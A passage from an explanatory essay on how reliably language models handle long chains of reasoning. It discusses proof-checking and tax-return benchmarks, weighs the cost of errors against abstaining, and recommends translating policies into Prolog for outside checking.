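The models in ProofGrid are mostly newer, but the form of the proofs probably matters too. Every ProofGrid step names the few earlier results it depends on, so a model can check it almost in isolation. Ordinary mathematical prose leaves many of these connections unstated. Anyone who wants a model to verify a long argument should therefore write it out in explicit steps first, though a proof checker may then be able to verify it instead.

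The planted errors in ProofGrid were also crude, such as a negated conclusion. A subtle mistake by a competent author could be harder to find.

### Tax returns as a test case

Tax returns are a realistic test because each one is a long series of small calculations that depend on one another. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got only about a third of returns completely right. Errors on one line carried over to later ones.

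Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, repeated the test with newer models and compared this approach with having the models write a tax program. Each box on a form becomes a small function in the program. One function limits the deduction for state and local taxes to $40,000, minus 30% of income above $500,000, but never to less than $10,000, so someone with an income of $550,000 can deduct at most $25,000. The system runs the program on practice returns, compares every box with the correct value, and has the model rewrite any function that gives a wrong result. The finished program has more than 10,000 lines. Han and colleagues then tested it on returns outside the practice set.

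| Share of returns completely right | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 38% | 40% | 40% | 6% |
| Model with web search | 66% | 64% | 48% | not given |
| Program, first version | 95% | 52.5% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Program, revised as a whole after running it | 100% | 95% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Program, faulty functions rewritten | 100% | 85% | 72.5% | 85% |

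GPT-6 alone got 83% of individual boxes right but only 38% of whole returns. Web search raised the share of correct returns to 66%, so missing information, and not just slips in a long calculation, caused many of the errors.

Han and colleagues credit the perfect score to their method of rewriting single functions. But GPT-6 also reached 100% when it revised the whole program, and the other three models did better with whole-program revision than with rewriting single functions. The main gain came from writing a program and correcting it against known answers.

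The comparison with unaided models is imprecise. The paper reports 51 test returns, but the percentages in the first two rows fit 50 returns and those in the other rows fit 40, so the two conditions may not have used the same returns. A perfect score on 40 returns is also compatible with a true accuracy as low as 93%.

### Weighing the cost of errors

The accuracy a user needs depends on the consequences of an error. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, calculated the cost of errors for 100 invented US tax cases. If the model overstates the tax, the taxpayer loses the difference. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10%, whichever is greater, the taxpayer pays a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. If the system declines to answer, the cost is $270, the average amount an American spends on filing.

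| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |
| GPT-5, one attempt | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, two attempts that must agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | $219 |
| DeepSeek R1, one attempt | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304 |
| DeepSeek R1, two attempts that must agree | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94 |
| o3, one attempt | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, writing a Prolog program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |

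GPT-5 was right three times out of four, but using it alone cost about as much as not using it. Requiring two attempts to agree helped R1 a great deal because it removed more than half of the errors, including the most expensive ones. For GPT-5, it removed 15 of 24 errors, but the remaining nine cost an average of almost $1,900 each. With only 100 cases, a few large errors can dominate the average, and the margin of error on GPT-5's cost is nearly as large as the cost itself.

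The same reasoning applies to the access policy. Suppose a manual review costs $20 and a wrong decision costs $500 on average. Using the model alone is then cheaper only if it gets fewer than 4% of requests wrong. At 99% accuracy per step, the model just about breaks even on Alice's request, which takes four rule applications. On requests that take 40, its errors would cost an average of about $165 per request, and it would need 99.9% accuracy per step to break even.

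For the longer policy, an outside check is the better choice. The model can translate the policy into Prolog once, and someone who knows the policy can review the translation and test it on past decisions. The Prolog interpreter can then decide every request. When a policy contains phrases that do not translate well, such as "reasonable business need", the model can list the rules and facts behind each decision for a person to review.

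A "yes" is easier to review than a "no". To check a "yes", the reviewer follows the list from the facts to the conclusion. To check a "no" under Alice's policy, the reviewer only has to confirm that one required fact is missing, because there is only one way to meet each condition. If a manager's exemption could replace the training, the reviewer would also have to confirm that no exemption exists.

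A model's limits hardly matter in many tasks, because the steps are few or a wrong answer is easy to detect. For example, a path through a network may be hard to find, but a program can check each link in it against the network's list of links. If checking an answer takes a minute and doing the work by hand takes an hour, even a model that is right half the time saves a lot of work. A model is a poor choice when a task needs many steps, errors have serious consequences, and checking an answer takes as long as working it out.
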